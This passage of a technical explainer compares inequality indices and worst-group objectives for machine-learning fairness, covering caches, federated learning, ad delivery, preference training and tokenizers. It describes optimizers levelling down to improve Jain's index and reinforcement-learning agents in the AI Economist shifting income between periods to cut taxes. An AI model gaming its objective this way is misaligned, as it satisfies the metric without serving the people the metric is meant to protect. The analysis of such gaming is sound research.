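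### What carries over to groups of people

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the hardware needs an even load even though uneven specialization may be necessary for the model. Developers balance the load across experts to keep processors busy and prevent collapse, and an idle expert isn't harmed. Load-balancing experiments therefore can't show whether equalizing accuracy between groups of people is worthwhile.

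Results from load balancing in mixture-of-experts models show that the strength of a penalty and the set of data it covers affect what a model learns. A developer who penalizes unequal group losses has to choose both. If the penalty covers only one small batch at a time, it also pushes the model to correct chance differences between groups that would cancel out over several batches.

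## Can the indices be gamed?

An inequality index can improve even when the model serves nobody better. An optimizer can improve it by making the model perform worse for the best-served groups. Participants, such as internet users or federated clients, can change what they do or report when a fairness rule affects what they get. Whoever reports the index can choose groups and quantities that give a flattering value.

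### Levelling down by the optimizer

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off, and it is often the easiest way to improve an index. In the running example, four groups have an accuracy of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.5. Raising the fifth group's accuracy by one percentage point increases Jain's index (J) about as much as lowering the other four by 1.8 points each. Training can nearly always make a model worse for some group, but improving it for the weak group may require data that nobody has collected.

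*A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (Flax, 2026) gives an example from a simulated cache for a language-model service. A cache keeps material in fast memory so that a server doesn't have to compute it again. This one handled four classes of material: users' documents, program code, standing instructions and conversation history. Documents and code each accounted for 45% of requests, and the other two for 5% each. Under a common rule that discards whatever has gone unused longest, the cache lacked the requested item (a "miss") for 19% of requests for documents and code, but for 54% and 60% of requests for the two rare classes.

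Flax's controller promotes material from each class into a protected part of the cache, and one version can also demote it. For each goal, an automatic search set the controller's four parameters after trying 100 combinations. The goals included a low miss ratio for the worst-served class and a low 1 − J, with J computed on the classes' hit rates. The byte miss ratio in this table is the share of requested data, rather than of requests, that the cache lacked.

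| What the search minimized | Worst class's miss ratio | Byte miss ratio | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (common rule) | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.911 |
| Worst class's miss ratio | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.975 |
| 1 − J, with demotion allowed | not given | 0.390 | not given |

The search that minimized 1 − J equalized the classes by demoting the well-served ones. The byte miss ratio rose from 0.235 to 0.390 without a matching gain for the worst class. When the search minimized the worst class's miss ratio instead, the controller never used demotion, although it could have.

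For example, the hit rates under the common rule are about 0.46, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.40. Cutting the two high rates to 0.60 would raise J from 0.91 to 0.97, almost as high as in the second row, without improving the hit rate of either rare class. The worst class's miss ratio would stay at 0.60, so a search that minimizes this ratio would not favor the cut.

These results come from a cache with simulated requests, not a trained model, and some of the figures are doubtful. The values of J in the table agree with the classes' hit rates to within 0.004. But the byte miss ratio of 0.455 is higher than any class's miss ratio, and those ratios average only 0.25 over all requests. Either the cache missed large items far more often than small ones, or the table contains an error. If 0.455 is correct, tuning for the worst class led to a higher byte miss ratio than tuning on Jain's index.

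Flax also reports a J of 0.997 and a worst miss ratio of 0.287 for a Jain-tuned controller, apparently one without demotion. That miss ratio doesn't fit this workload, where a direct search for the lowest worst-class ratio reached only 0.454, but it would fit the most balanced of the four simulated workloads, where the direct search reached 0.290. If the result comes from that workload, tuning on Jain's index did about as well for the worst class as targeting that class directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an optimizer can exploit Jain's index by levelling down, but not that it usually will.

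### Levelling down in classifiers and advertising

Trained classifiers level down too. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) cites 2023 research which observed that methods for enforcing fairness often work partly by increasing harm to some groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom". In its extreme example, the goal is to give every group positive predictions at the same rate, and a classifier that predicts "yes" for everyone meets it perfectly, however many of its predictions are wrong.

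The best measurements come from a system Meta deployed for housing ads. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make the audience of each housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it. Under the agreement, the mismatch is half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between a group's share of eligible users and its share of the times the ad was shown. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but the ad is shown 40% to men and 60% to women, the mismatch is 0.1. Like the four indices, this measures only how outcomes are divided. Meta's system regularly checks the mismatch and adjusts the ad's bids for users to reduce it.

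Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with the system switched on for one ad in each pair. Every ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the mismatch was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. But the system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on.

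The two ads in a pair ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference. The loss was avoidable, though, because when Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

### Is levelling down always wrong?

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the *levelling-down objection* famous in the 1990s. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes it as the view that less inequality isn't desirable if it requires lowering the better-off group to the level of the worse-off one.

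Some defenders of equal error rates reply that inequality can be wrong because of how it arose, for instance through discrimination, and not only because of how well off people end up. This argument may justify withdrawing a model that treats one group unjustly, even if the other group loses a useful service. It is a much weaker reason to train on an inequality index, because the index doesn't depend on how the inequality arose.

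Another reply is that scarcity can make losses unavoidable. If a hospital can offer follow-up care to only 100 patients, giving more places to one group takes them from another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes these losses from those caused by the method of enforcing fairness. Losses from scarcity are also easier to defend, because each place one person loses goes to someone else.

The same problem arises with standards other than equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a developer could instead require the same share of each group to be above a minimum level of welfare. A model could meet this requirement by lowering the share in every group.

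### Participants who split or shift

An index counts every entry in the outcome vector as one member, so a participant who can create entries can gain from a rule that equalizes them. The network engineer Bob Briscoe made this argument about internet connections in a 2007 draft for the standards body IETF. Many systems try to give connections that share a link equal speeds, but a user can open as many connections as they like.

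Suppose two neighbours share a link of 100 megabits per second. One opens a single connection and the other opens nine. Each connection gets 10 megabits per second, so Jain's index over connections is 1, its maximum. But one neighbour gets 10 megabits per second and the other gets 90, so the index over people is 0.61.

Users can also strengthen the effect by cooperating. If three pairs of computers relay parts of each other's traffic, their three connections can appear as nine. A fourth pair that doesn't join in then gets one-tenth of the link's capacity, while each of the others gets three-tenths. Users can gain by keeping connections open for longer, too. The IETF draft compares this to a refugee camp where each loaf of bread is divided equally among whoever is in the queue, but one person joins every queue.

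Briscoe's remedy is to hold people and organizations responsible for the congestion they cause, which engineers can measure as the amount of each user's data that the network drops. That total doesn't depend on how many connections carry the data. Fifteen years later, Islam and colleagues noted that researchers still commonly compared speeds per connection.

Federated learning has the same weakness if one organization can register as several clients. Liu's FedGA gives more weight to clients with low accuracy, and a parameter λ controls how strong this effect is. In the running example, the weak client has a weight of 0.28 at λ = 1. Registering three times with the same data would raise its combined weight to 0.48. At λ = 5, doing so would slightly lower its weight, from 0.70 to a combined 0.68.

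Participants can also move outcomes between periods. In the AI Economist, a simulated economy that Salesforce researchers presented in 2020, agents earn income by trading and building, and a planner that also learns sets their taxes. The planner's reward is total income times equality, where equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient in the n − 1 version. Some agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their taxes.

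Agents can reduce their tax by shifting income between periods if the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 50 coins in total, while one that earns 100 in one period and nothing in the other pays 30. Shifting income can also make agents look more unequal in a single period than they are over time. Even so, the product of equality and productivity was about 16% higher under the planner's taxes than under a well-known formula from tax economics.

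### Selfish and dishonest clients

A federated client may want the shared model to fit its own data rather than everyone's. In *FairRFL*, Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied such selfish clients, which exaggerate their updates to pull the model in their direction. The experiments trained models to classify photographs and recognize physical activities, using 50 clients with very different data. A single selfish client could raise accuracy on its own data by up to 39%, and the variance of accuracy between clients more than quadrupled.

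Giving more weight to clients with high losses did not stop this. One selfish client did about as well under such a rule as under ordinary averaging. When 15 of the 50 clients were selfish, their exaggerated updates counteracted each other, so none gained much and average accuracy fell. The fairness rule made training more stable when the exaggeration was mild, but on the activity data it made matters worse when the exaggeration was strong.

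In Augello and colleagues' method, the server detects updates of unusual size and scales them back instead of discarding them, since a selfish client may hold data that no one else has. At the threshold they chose, the server flagged all the selfish clients and some honest ones. Together with a fairness rule that adapts during training, the scaling kept accuracy nearly the same for selfish and honest clients.

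Dishonest reports are harder to detect. FedGA relies on accuracies that clients measure themselves. In the running example with λ = 5, a client with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 0.08. If it reports 0.5 instead, its weight rises to 0.38, and the weight of the client whose accuracy really is 0.5 falls from 0.70 to 0.38.

A client can also exploit a fairness rule while reporting honestly. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) examines FairFed, which gives a client less weight the further its score for disparity between groups is from the average. A malicious client can keep nearly the highest possible weight by matching the average, even if that average is bad. *Fairis* cites an earlier study of census data in which one malicious client increased disparity under FairFed by 16.7% or 46.4%, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

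Trivedi and colleagues instead make a client's weight proportional to η − F, where F is the client's disparity score, from 0 to 1, and η is a constant just above 1. With η = 1.01, clients with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 get weights of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.15. On Taiwanese credit data, this cut a malicious client's weight by 41% to 54%, compared with giving all clients equal weight. The method gives no protection when honest clients' models are about as unfair as the malicious one. It also assumes that clients report their scores honestly. To verify a score, the server would need proof that the client computed it correctly, not just confirmation of who sent it.

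### How a reporter can improve the number

A developer can improve an index without changing the model or its users, by choosing which groups to list. Suppose the five groups in the running example are equally large. This table shows three ways to report the same model.

| Groups in the report | J on accuracy | J on error rates | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.963 | 0.559 | 0.5 |
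| Weak group merged with a strong one | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.7 |
| Each strong group split into ten | 0.995 | 0.760 | 0.5 |

Merging groups hides the weak group in an average, while splitting keeps it visible but alongside 40 groups that have no problem. By choosing the groups and the quantity, a developer could report any value in the table from 0.559 to 0.995 without making a false statement.

If the developer weights each group by its number of people, splitting the strong groups no longer raises J on accuracy, which stays at 0.963. Merging groups still raises it, to 0.986.

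Merging groups can hide inequality completely. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.95 for young women and older men, and 0.60 for young men and older women, with equal numbers in each group. Women, men, young people and older people all average 0.775. Separate reports by sex and by age would each show perfect equality, but J for the four groups is 0.951. Computer scientists call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

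Meta's agreement leaves the company two choices of this kind. It counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. By that count, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no mismatch between men and women. Jain's index for the two groups would be 1 for appearances but 0.51 for people reached.

The agreement also sets targets for a share of ads, counting each ad equally however often it was shown. For example, 81% of ads shown at least 1,000 times must have a mismatch of 10% or less for race. Imana and colleagues tested how many appearances the remaining 19% could account for, using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. Exempting the most-shown 19% would leave out 78.9% of all appearances, whereas exempting a random 19% would leave out only about 19%. They don't claim that Meta does this, but the external reviewer who checks compliance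 works from figures that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the same legal targets. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was about 43% to 44% Black when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, 55% to 60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% Black when they used none of these labels. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that its system uses a fairness method unless the company also publishes the target.

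### Do the repairs work?

**Multiplying Jain's index by the mean** removes most of the reward for levelling down. If S is the sum of the outcomes and Q is the sum of their squares, the product is S³/(n²Q). Differentiating shows that lowering an outcome raises the product only if the outcome is above 1.5 · Q/S, whereas the threshold for Jain's index alone is Q/S. In the running example, the product's threshold is 1.28, which no accuracy can exceed.

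Using the product would also have ruled out the hypothetical cut in the cache's hit rates, because the product is 0.50 after the cut, compared with 0.57 under the common rule and 0.65 for the controller tuned on the worst class. But when one group is far ahead, making that group worse can still raise the product. For example, if nine groups have an accuracy of 0.5 and a tenth has 1.0, the product rises when the tenth group's accuracy falls to 0.89.

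Sen's welfare function, the mean times 1 − G, has no such threshold if G is the n version of the Gini coefficient. The AI Economist's planner uses the n − 1 version, which gives the richest agent's income no weight. With two agents, equality times productivity is twice the lower income, so reducing the richer agent's income to that of the poorer one would leave the planner's objective unchanged.

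**A floor on each group's result** protects a group only down to the level the developer sets. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) lets developers set a minimum recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) for every group. In cancer detection, this would limit the share of cases the model misses in any group of patients. But according to the toolkit's documentation, a group's recall may still fall if overall accuracy rises and recall stays at or above the minimum. A floor of 0.6 allows two groups' recall to change from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6.

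A stricter version uses each group's result under the existing model as its floor. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* defines "no harm" this way, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* mentions combining such a baseline with equality as one possible requirement. The floor rules out levelling down from the existing model, but it may also rule out equality. If no available method can raise the weak group's accuracy from 0.5 to the strong group's 0.9, no model can satisfy both the floor and equality.

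Sampling noise also makes the stricter floor hard to check. Suppose a new model is exactly as accurate as the old one for each of ten groups, and the developer tests each model on a fresh sample of 100 examples per group. The chance that the new model scores at least as well in all ten groups is well under 1%. The developer therefore has to allow a small drop, and small drops can add up over successive updates unless each update is compared with the original model.

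Forbidding demotion made no difference to how the cache behaved when Flax tuned for the worst class. Even with demotion forbidden, documents and code lost some of their space as the cache promoted the rare classes, and their miss ratio rose from 0.19 to 0.23. The figures for the Jain-tuned controller are unclear, so we can't tell how well the restriction protects Jain's index.

In model training, the equivalent is to replace negative weights on group losses with zero. With the variance penalty described earlier, losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 can give the three groups weights in the ratio −1:−1:5, and the negative weights push the first two groups' losses up. Setting those weights to zero removes that push, but each step then aims to reduce only the third group's loss, so the other two may still rise.

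Flax recommends optimizing the worst class's result and reporting Jain's index alongside it. In the cache, this raised the index from 0.911 to 0.975, even though the index wasn't the target. However, the optimized and reported numbers need to have different weaknesses. Reporting the coefficient of variation provides no separate check on a developer who optimizes Jain's index, because each can be calculated from the other.

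The separation is also lost if the developer uses the reported index to choose between models. Someone who trains 20 versions and publishes the one with the highest Jain's index has optimized the index, even if the training loss never included it. To keep the index informative, the developer can choose the model by other criteria, decide on the groups, the quantity measured and the index before training, and publish every group's result.

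## How do the results compare with worst-group metrics?

A developer who has measured every group's accuracy can skip the inequality index and look at the lowest figure, called the *worst-group accuracy*. In the running example, with four groups at 0.9 and one at 0.5, it is 0.5. With many groups or clients, researchers often average over a fixed share of the worst-off instead, as Liu does with the worst-served tenth of clients. Many also report the gap between the best and the worst, which is 0.4 in the example.

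These metrics can rank two models differently. The earlier rival model has an accuracy of 0.94 for three groups and 0.64 for two. It has a higher worst-group accuracy than the running example (0.64 against 0.50) and a smaller gap (0.30 against 0.40), but a lower average accuracy over the worst two-fifths of the groups (0.64 against 0.70).

The gap has the same weakness as an inequality index, because it ignores how good the outcomes are. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports training language models on preference pairs to answer survey questions as particular demographic groups do. After training, the models picked every group's most common answer more often. Yet the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in every comparison, including those by income and marital status, where the groups had started almost level. A developer who tracked only the gap would have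 rejected training that helped every group, whereas worst-group accuracy would have shown an improvement.

### What an index guarantees about the worst group

A good value of Jain's index (J) puts a lower limit on the worst group's accuracy, but the limit is useful only when there are few groups. Suppose the worst group is d below the mean. The other n − 1 groups must then be d above the mean in total, and their squared deviations are smallest if each is d/(n − 1) above it. The sum of all squared deviations, nσ², is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), so d is at most σ√(n − 1). In terms of the coefficient of variation (CV):

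minimum ≥ μ · (1 − CV · √(n − 1))

In the running example, this gives 0.82 × (1 − 0.195 × 2) = 0.5. The limit is exact here because the other four groups are equal. The n version of the Gini coefficient has a similar limit, μ · (1 − nG), which also gives 0.5.

With more groups, a single failing group has less effect on Jain's index (J). If 49 groups have the same accuracy and one has zero, J is 0.98. To guarantee that the worst group has at least half the mean accuracy, J must be at least 0.941 with five groups, 0.995 with 50 and 0.99975 with 1,000.

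Raising the worst group's accuracy far enough guarantees a high Jain index (J) on accuracies, however many groups there are. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, if the worst group's accuracy is m, the best group's is at most 1/m times as high. By the limit that Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved, J is then at least 4m/(1 + m)². For example, if the worst group has an accuracy of 0.8, J cannot be below 0.987. But a high J doesn't ensure a high minimum. With 50 groups, J can be 0.987 even if one group has less than a quarter of the mean accuracy.

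### From the mean to the minimum

Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent (E) connects the average to the worst group on a single scale. At an inequality aversion (ε) of 0, E is the mean. As ε grows, E approaches the lowest outcome:

| Inequality aversion (ε) | E for the running example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.597 |
| 50 | 0.517 |
| infinite | 0.500 |

When ε is above 1, E is at most n^(1/(ε − 1)) times the minimum. At ε = 10, E is within 20% of the minimum for five groups, but it can be more than twice the minimum for 1,000 groups. A developer with many groups needs a much higher ε to protect the worst one.

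Sen's measure is the average of the lower of two randomly drawn accuracies. It can also be moved toward worst-group accuracy by taking the lowest of more than two draws. In the running example, the average is 0.756 with two draws and 0.543 with ten, and it gets closer to the worst group's 0.5 as the number of draws increases.

E approaches the minimum, while the Atkinson index approaches 1 − minimum/μ, which still improves if the better-served groups get worse. E is therefore the better objective for moving gradually from average accuracy towards the worst group.

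### Training for the worst group

The best-known method of training for the worst group is *group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. It minimizes the highest group loss by giving each group a weight and solving

minimize over models: the maximum over weights of Σ αᵍ · Lᵍ

where Lᵍ is the loss of group g, and the weights αᵍ are non-negative and sum to 1. For any given model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training shifts the weights gradually. In this version, N is the number of examples and N_g is the number in group g:

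```
start with a weight a[g] for each group
for each step:
    draw a training example at random; let g be its group
    loss = the model's loss on this example * N / N_g
    a[g] = a[g] * exp(eta * loss)
    divide all the weights by their sum
    take a gradient step on a[g] * loss
```

The factor N/N_g compensates for examples from small groups appearing less often. Suppose three equally large groups have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and η (eta) is 0.01. If the losses did not change, the third group's weight would rise from 0.33 to about 0.62 after 100 steps and to more than 0.99 after 500. Group DRO's weights are never negative, so it never trains the model to increase a group's loss, whereas the variance penalty did so with the same three losses.

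The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a group that catches up keeps its high weight until the other groups accumulate enough loss to offset it. FedGA instead computes its weights from the latest accuracies.

In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) propose a simpler method without weights. At each step, the method measures every group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draws one example from the group with the highest loss, and takes a gradient step on it. They prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the average of the models from all T steps approaches the best achievable value, with an error proportional to 1/√T. A second method has an error proportional to 1/T, but it reweights all the data at each step, which requires a full pass over the data.

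A worst-group objective doesn't reward levelling down, but it can still allow it. If accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.5, the minimum stays the same, so the objective scores both models equally. Abernethy and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they present this approach as an alternative to levelling down because it makes a group worse only if doing so helps the worst one.

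Group DRO seems to work well when a model has learned a shortcut that fails for some groups. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions about financial regulation, summarizes the original results as a significant gain in worst-group accuracy with a small drop in average accuracy.

### The version for preference data

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to preference pairs. Each group's loss is its average loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method. The prompt names the group, so the model can learn to answer differently for different groups.

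They tested it on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. The number of questions per country ranged from 309 (China) to 712 (Japan). They used IPO instead of DPO. IPO is a variant that pushes each preference margin towards a fixed target rather than ever higher.

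Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and a higher worst-group accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses. It also narrowed the gap in losses between the best- and worst-served countries. Ramesh and colleagues published these results as graphs, without exact figures. Training gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the groups follow the paper's list of countries. Japan has the most data, so a shortage of examples did not cause its low score. The model was already worse at these two groups' questions before preference training.

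Experiments on artificial data used two groups and 300 preference pairs. When one group was four times as large as the other but their preferences were equally easy to learn, weighting examples by group size did nearly as well as the robust method, and in one setup exactly as well. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues say it offers little benefit if groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

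Later work has changed what models are trained to be robust against. *TPO* (2026) criticizes Group DRO for treating each group's data as fixed, and adds protection against changes in the prompts and preferences within a group. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects against differences between the training data and the preferences a model meets later. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) learns separate reward functions for subpopulations and maximizes the lowest reward. *MGDA-Decoupled* balances objectives such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than groups of people, and looks for updates that improve all of them at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits methods like MaxMin-RLHF with making explicit how they combine people's preferences, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

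### Training one model both ways

Few experiments train the same model once on an inequality index and once on a worst-group metric. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma on survey questions from many countries, treating each country as a federated client. Each client scored the model's answer to a question by how well it matched local opinion, and the server combined the scores into one reward.

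The study compared four ways of combining the scores: the minimum, the average, the maximum and a switching rule. The switching rule uses a "fairness index" defined as 1 / (1 + CV²), which is Jain's index. If the index is at least 0.9, the server uses the average. Otherwise, it gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far.

In one task, the model ranked four possible answers by popularity, and earned 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for getting the first, second, third and fourth positions right. These are the results when the same score served as both the reward and the test:

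| Reward | Jain's index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rule | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The switching rule had the best index and the highest average score, but the worst-served country scored highest when training used the plain average. Srewa and colleagues say their rule had the highest minimum in this comparison, but the 0.61 they quote is its average score. Training on the minimum gave the lowest minimum. With two other rewards in the same task, it again failed to produce the highest minimum on this score.

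One likely reason is that the server took the minimum separately for each question. If one country scores 1 and 0 on two questions and another scores 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 both times, although each country averages 0.5. Training on these minima therefore differs from helping the country with the lowest average.

The switching rule's success is also hard to attribute to the index, because the rule reweights countries by their past scores as well. Switching also changes the size of the reward. The countries' weights sum to 1, so with ten countries and scores around 0.5, the average is about 0.5 but the weighted formula gives only about 0.05. If the server checks the index for each answer, answers that suit all countries equally get a much larger reward, regardless of the weights.

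Other comparisons are less direct. In the cache simulation, tuning for the worst-served class also raised Jain's index, while one search that targeted the index made the classes more equal by worsening service for the better-served ones. FedGA improved both the Gini coefficient and the accuracy of the worst-served tenth on CIFAR-10, but Liu did not compare it with Group DRO.

### A worst-group rule that lowers the Gini coefficient

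The clearest case where a worst-group rule improves an inequality index is in *tokenizers*, which split text into the tokens that a language model reads. Many services charge by the token, so people pay more if their language needs more tokens to say the same thing.

Byte-pair encoding, a standard way to build a tokenizer, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. Most merges therefore benefit the languages with the most text. Before each merge, the algorithm in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language.

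They built tokenizers with 128,000 tokens for 30 languages and measured the Gini coefficient of token counts across languages, using translations of the same sentences. The tokens per line in this table were calculated from the published compression rates.

| How the algorithm chooses merges | Gini | Tokens per line |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent pair overall | 0.064 | 36.4 |
| Worst-served language first | 0.007 | 36.2 |
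| Worst-served language first, with a cap | 0.009 | 36.0 |
| Half overall, then half worst-served first | 0.015 | 36.0 |

The worst-group rule cut the Gini coefficient by 89% without increasing the average number of tokens. Language models with three billion parameters did about as well with two of the new tokenizers as with the ordinary one, and most of the differences across 22 languages were within the margin of error.

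Without the cap, the algorithm could keep choosing the worst-served language even when further merges barely help it, wasting the rest of the vocabulary. This is a common problem in worst-group training. The cap makes a language ineligible once it has accounted for about seven of the last 100 choices. Adding the cap raised the Gini coefficient only from 0.007 to 0.009.

The rule also depends on identifying the worst-served language correctly. For developers without translated text, Foroutan and colleagues offer a version that compares each language with an estimated target. This version reduced the Gini coefficient only to 0.040, probably because the training text covers different subjects in different languages.

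Other researchers have confirmed the gain in evenness. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compared several kinds of tokenizer, and the parity-aware one had the lowest Gini coefficient at every vocabulary size, with competitive compression. A tokenizer called MYTE also had a fairly low Gini coefficient but compressed text the worst, so the coefficient alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a tokenizer. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, considered the Gini coefficient alongside three other measures when choosing its tokenizer.

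The improvement may leave speakers of the best-served language worse off. In *MoTo* (2026), a parity-aware tokenizer had a Gini coefficient of 0.011 but needed 31% more tokens for English than the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. An ordinary multilingual tokenizer needed 10% more, so only part of the increase comes from the worst-group rule. The Gini coefficient also depends on the unit of measurement. In the same comparison, a model that reads single bytes gets a perfect 0 if the coefficient is calculated from tokens per byte, because every byte is one token in every language.

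A worst-group rule suits tokenizers unusually well because developers can count tokens exactly, and merging a frequent pair nearly always helps the chosen language. By contrast, accuracy measurements are noisy, and extra training may not help a group at all.

### Measures for face recognition

Face recognition systems can wrongly match photos of two different people (a *false match*) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a *false non-match*). Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) compared three ways to summarize how these errors differ between groups in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. One came from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, and another from scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third, GARBE, is their own and uses the n − 1 version of the Gini coefficient.

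They applied all three measures to NIST's published error rates for 126 algorithms and eight groups defined by race and gender. Each measure combines the two kinds of error using weights that the user sets, and here they weighted both equally.

| Measure | Calculation for each kind of error | Results for the 126 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Idiap's | 1 minus the largest gap between groups | over 95% between 0.9 and 1 |
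| NIST scientists' | highest group rate divided by the lowest | 2.4 to 26.4 |
| GARBE | Gini coefficient of the group rates | 0.165 to 0.618 |

False matches barely affect Idiap's measure because they are so rare. For one algorithm, false non-match rates ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, while false match rates ranged from about 0.001% to 0.05%. The gap in false matches typically made up half of the result only when it was given a weight of at least 0.99. Yet if police compared a photo with a million others, these rates would produce roughly ten false matches for one group and 500 for another.

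The ratio reflects this difference, but it has no upper limit and is undefined when a group has no errors. GARBE avoids both problems, but it is undefined if no group has any errors of one kind. Howard and colleagues also acknowledge that merging groups can make GARBE look better, as it can with Jain's index.

None of the three measures includes the worst group's error rate. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against the overall false non-match rate and kept only algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both, which reduced the list from 126 to nine. At one end was an algorithm with an overall rate of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, and another had 0.38% and 0.37. A buyer would probably want to know which algorithm fails its worst-served group less often, but can't tell from these figures.

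### Problems with aiming at the minimum

Noise affects the lowest result more than it affects the average. Suppose ten groups all have a true accuracy of 0.8, and the developer tests each on 100 examples. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 0.74 on average, and with 100 groups it will be about 0.70. Training that responds to these figures will favour whichever group scored lowest by chance. Jain's index on accuracies barely changes with the same noise. Abernethy and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a model trained to improve its worst group's results can do on new data than in training. The limit depends on the size of the smallest group, and roughly doubles if that group has a quarter as many examples.

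A single hard group can also take over training. If annotators labelled one group's examples carelessly, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and Group DRO will give it nearly all the weight. Abernethy and colleagues suggest mixing examples from the whole population into each group's data. If a share p of the examples comes from the whole population, training minimizes

(1 − p) · highest group loss + p · average loss

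Ramesh and colleagues propose the same kind of compromise. With p = 0.5 and the three equally large groups from before, the group with a loss of 1.4 would get two-thirds of the weight and the other two a sixth each. In their artificial data, moving from the average towards the worst group steadily lowered the highest loss and raised the average loss, so the developer has to decide how much increase in the average loss to accept for a lower highest loss.

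Worst-group training can overfit too, because it may rely heavily on a few examples. In some experiments on artificial data, the group-robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse actions for the group with the largest errors. Large neural networks can also often fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves little basis for adjusting the group weights.

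The minimum also depends only on the worst-off group. If a model with 0.51 accuracy for every group replaced the one in the running example, one group would gain 0.01 and the other four would lose 0.39 each. The new model would still do better on worst-group accuracy, but it would do better on Atkinson's measure only if ε were above about 82, far higher than the values in the LinkedIn example. Averaging over a worst-off share, or using a moderate ε, avoids such extreme trade-offs.

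Training in small batches can also overstate the worst-group loss, a problem that *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies in recommender systems. An ordinary loss is a sum over examples, so its average over small batches is a good estimate of the whole. The worst group, however, can change from batch to batch. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 in one batch, and 0.8 and 0.2 in the next. Each group averages 0.5, so the true worst-group loss is 0.5, but the average of the two batches' worst losses is 0.8.

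In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, training ended further from the best solution when batches were smaller or there were more groups. Xu and colleagues reduced this error by carrying group information from one batch to the next and using it to set the groups' weights. They note that objectives based on the Gini coefficient or power means have a similar problem, so the problem is not a reason to choose an index over a worst-group objective.

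### When a better minimum does not mean a smaller gap

A worst-group objective can also improve without narrowing the differences between groups. If two groups' accuracies rise from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.9, the minimum is higher, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.35.

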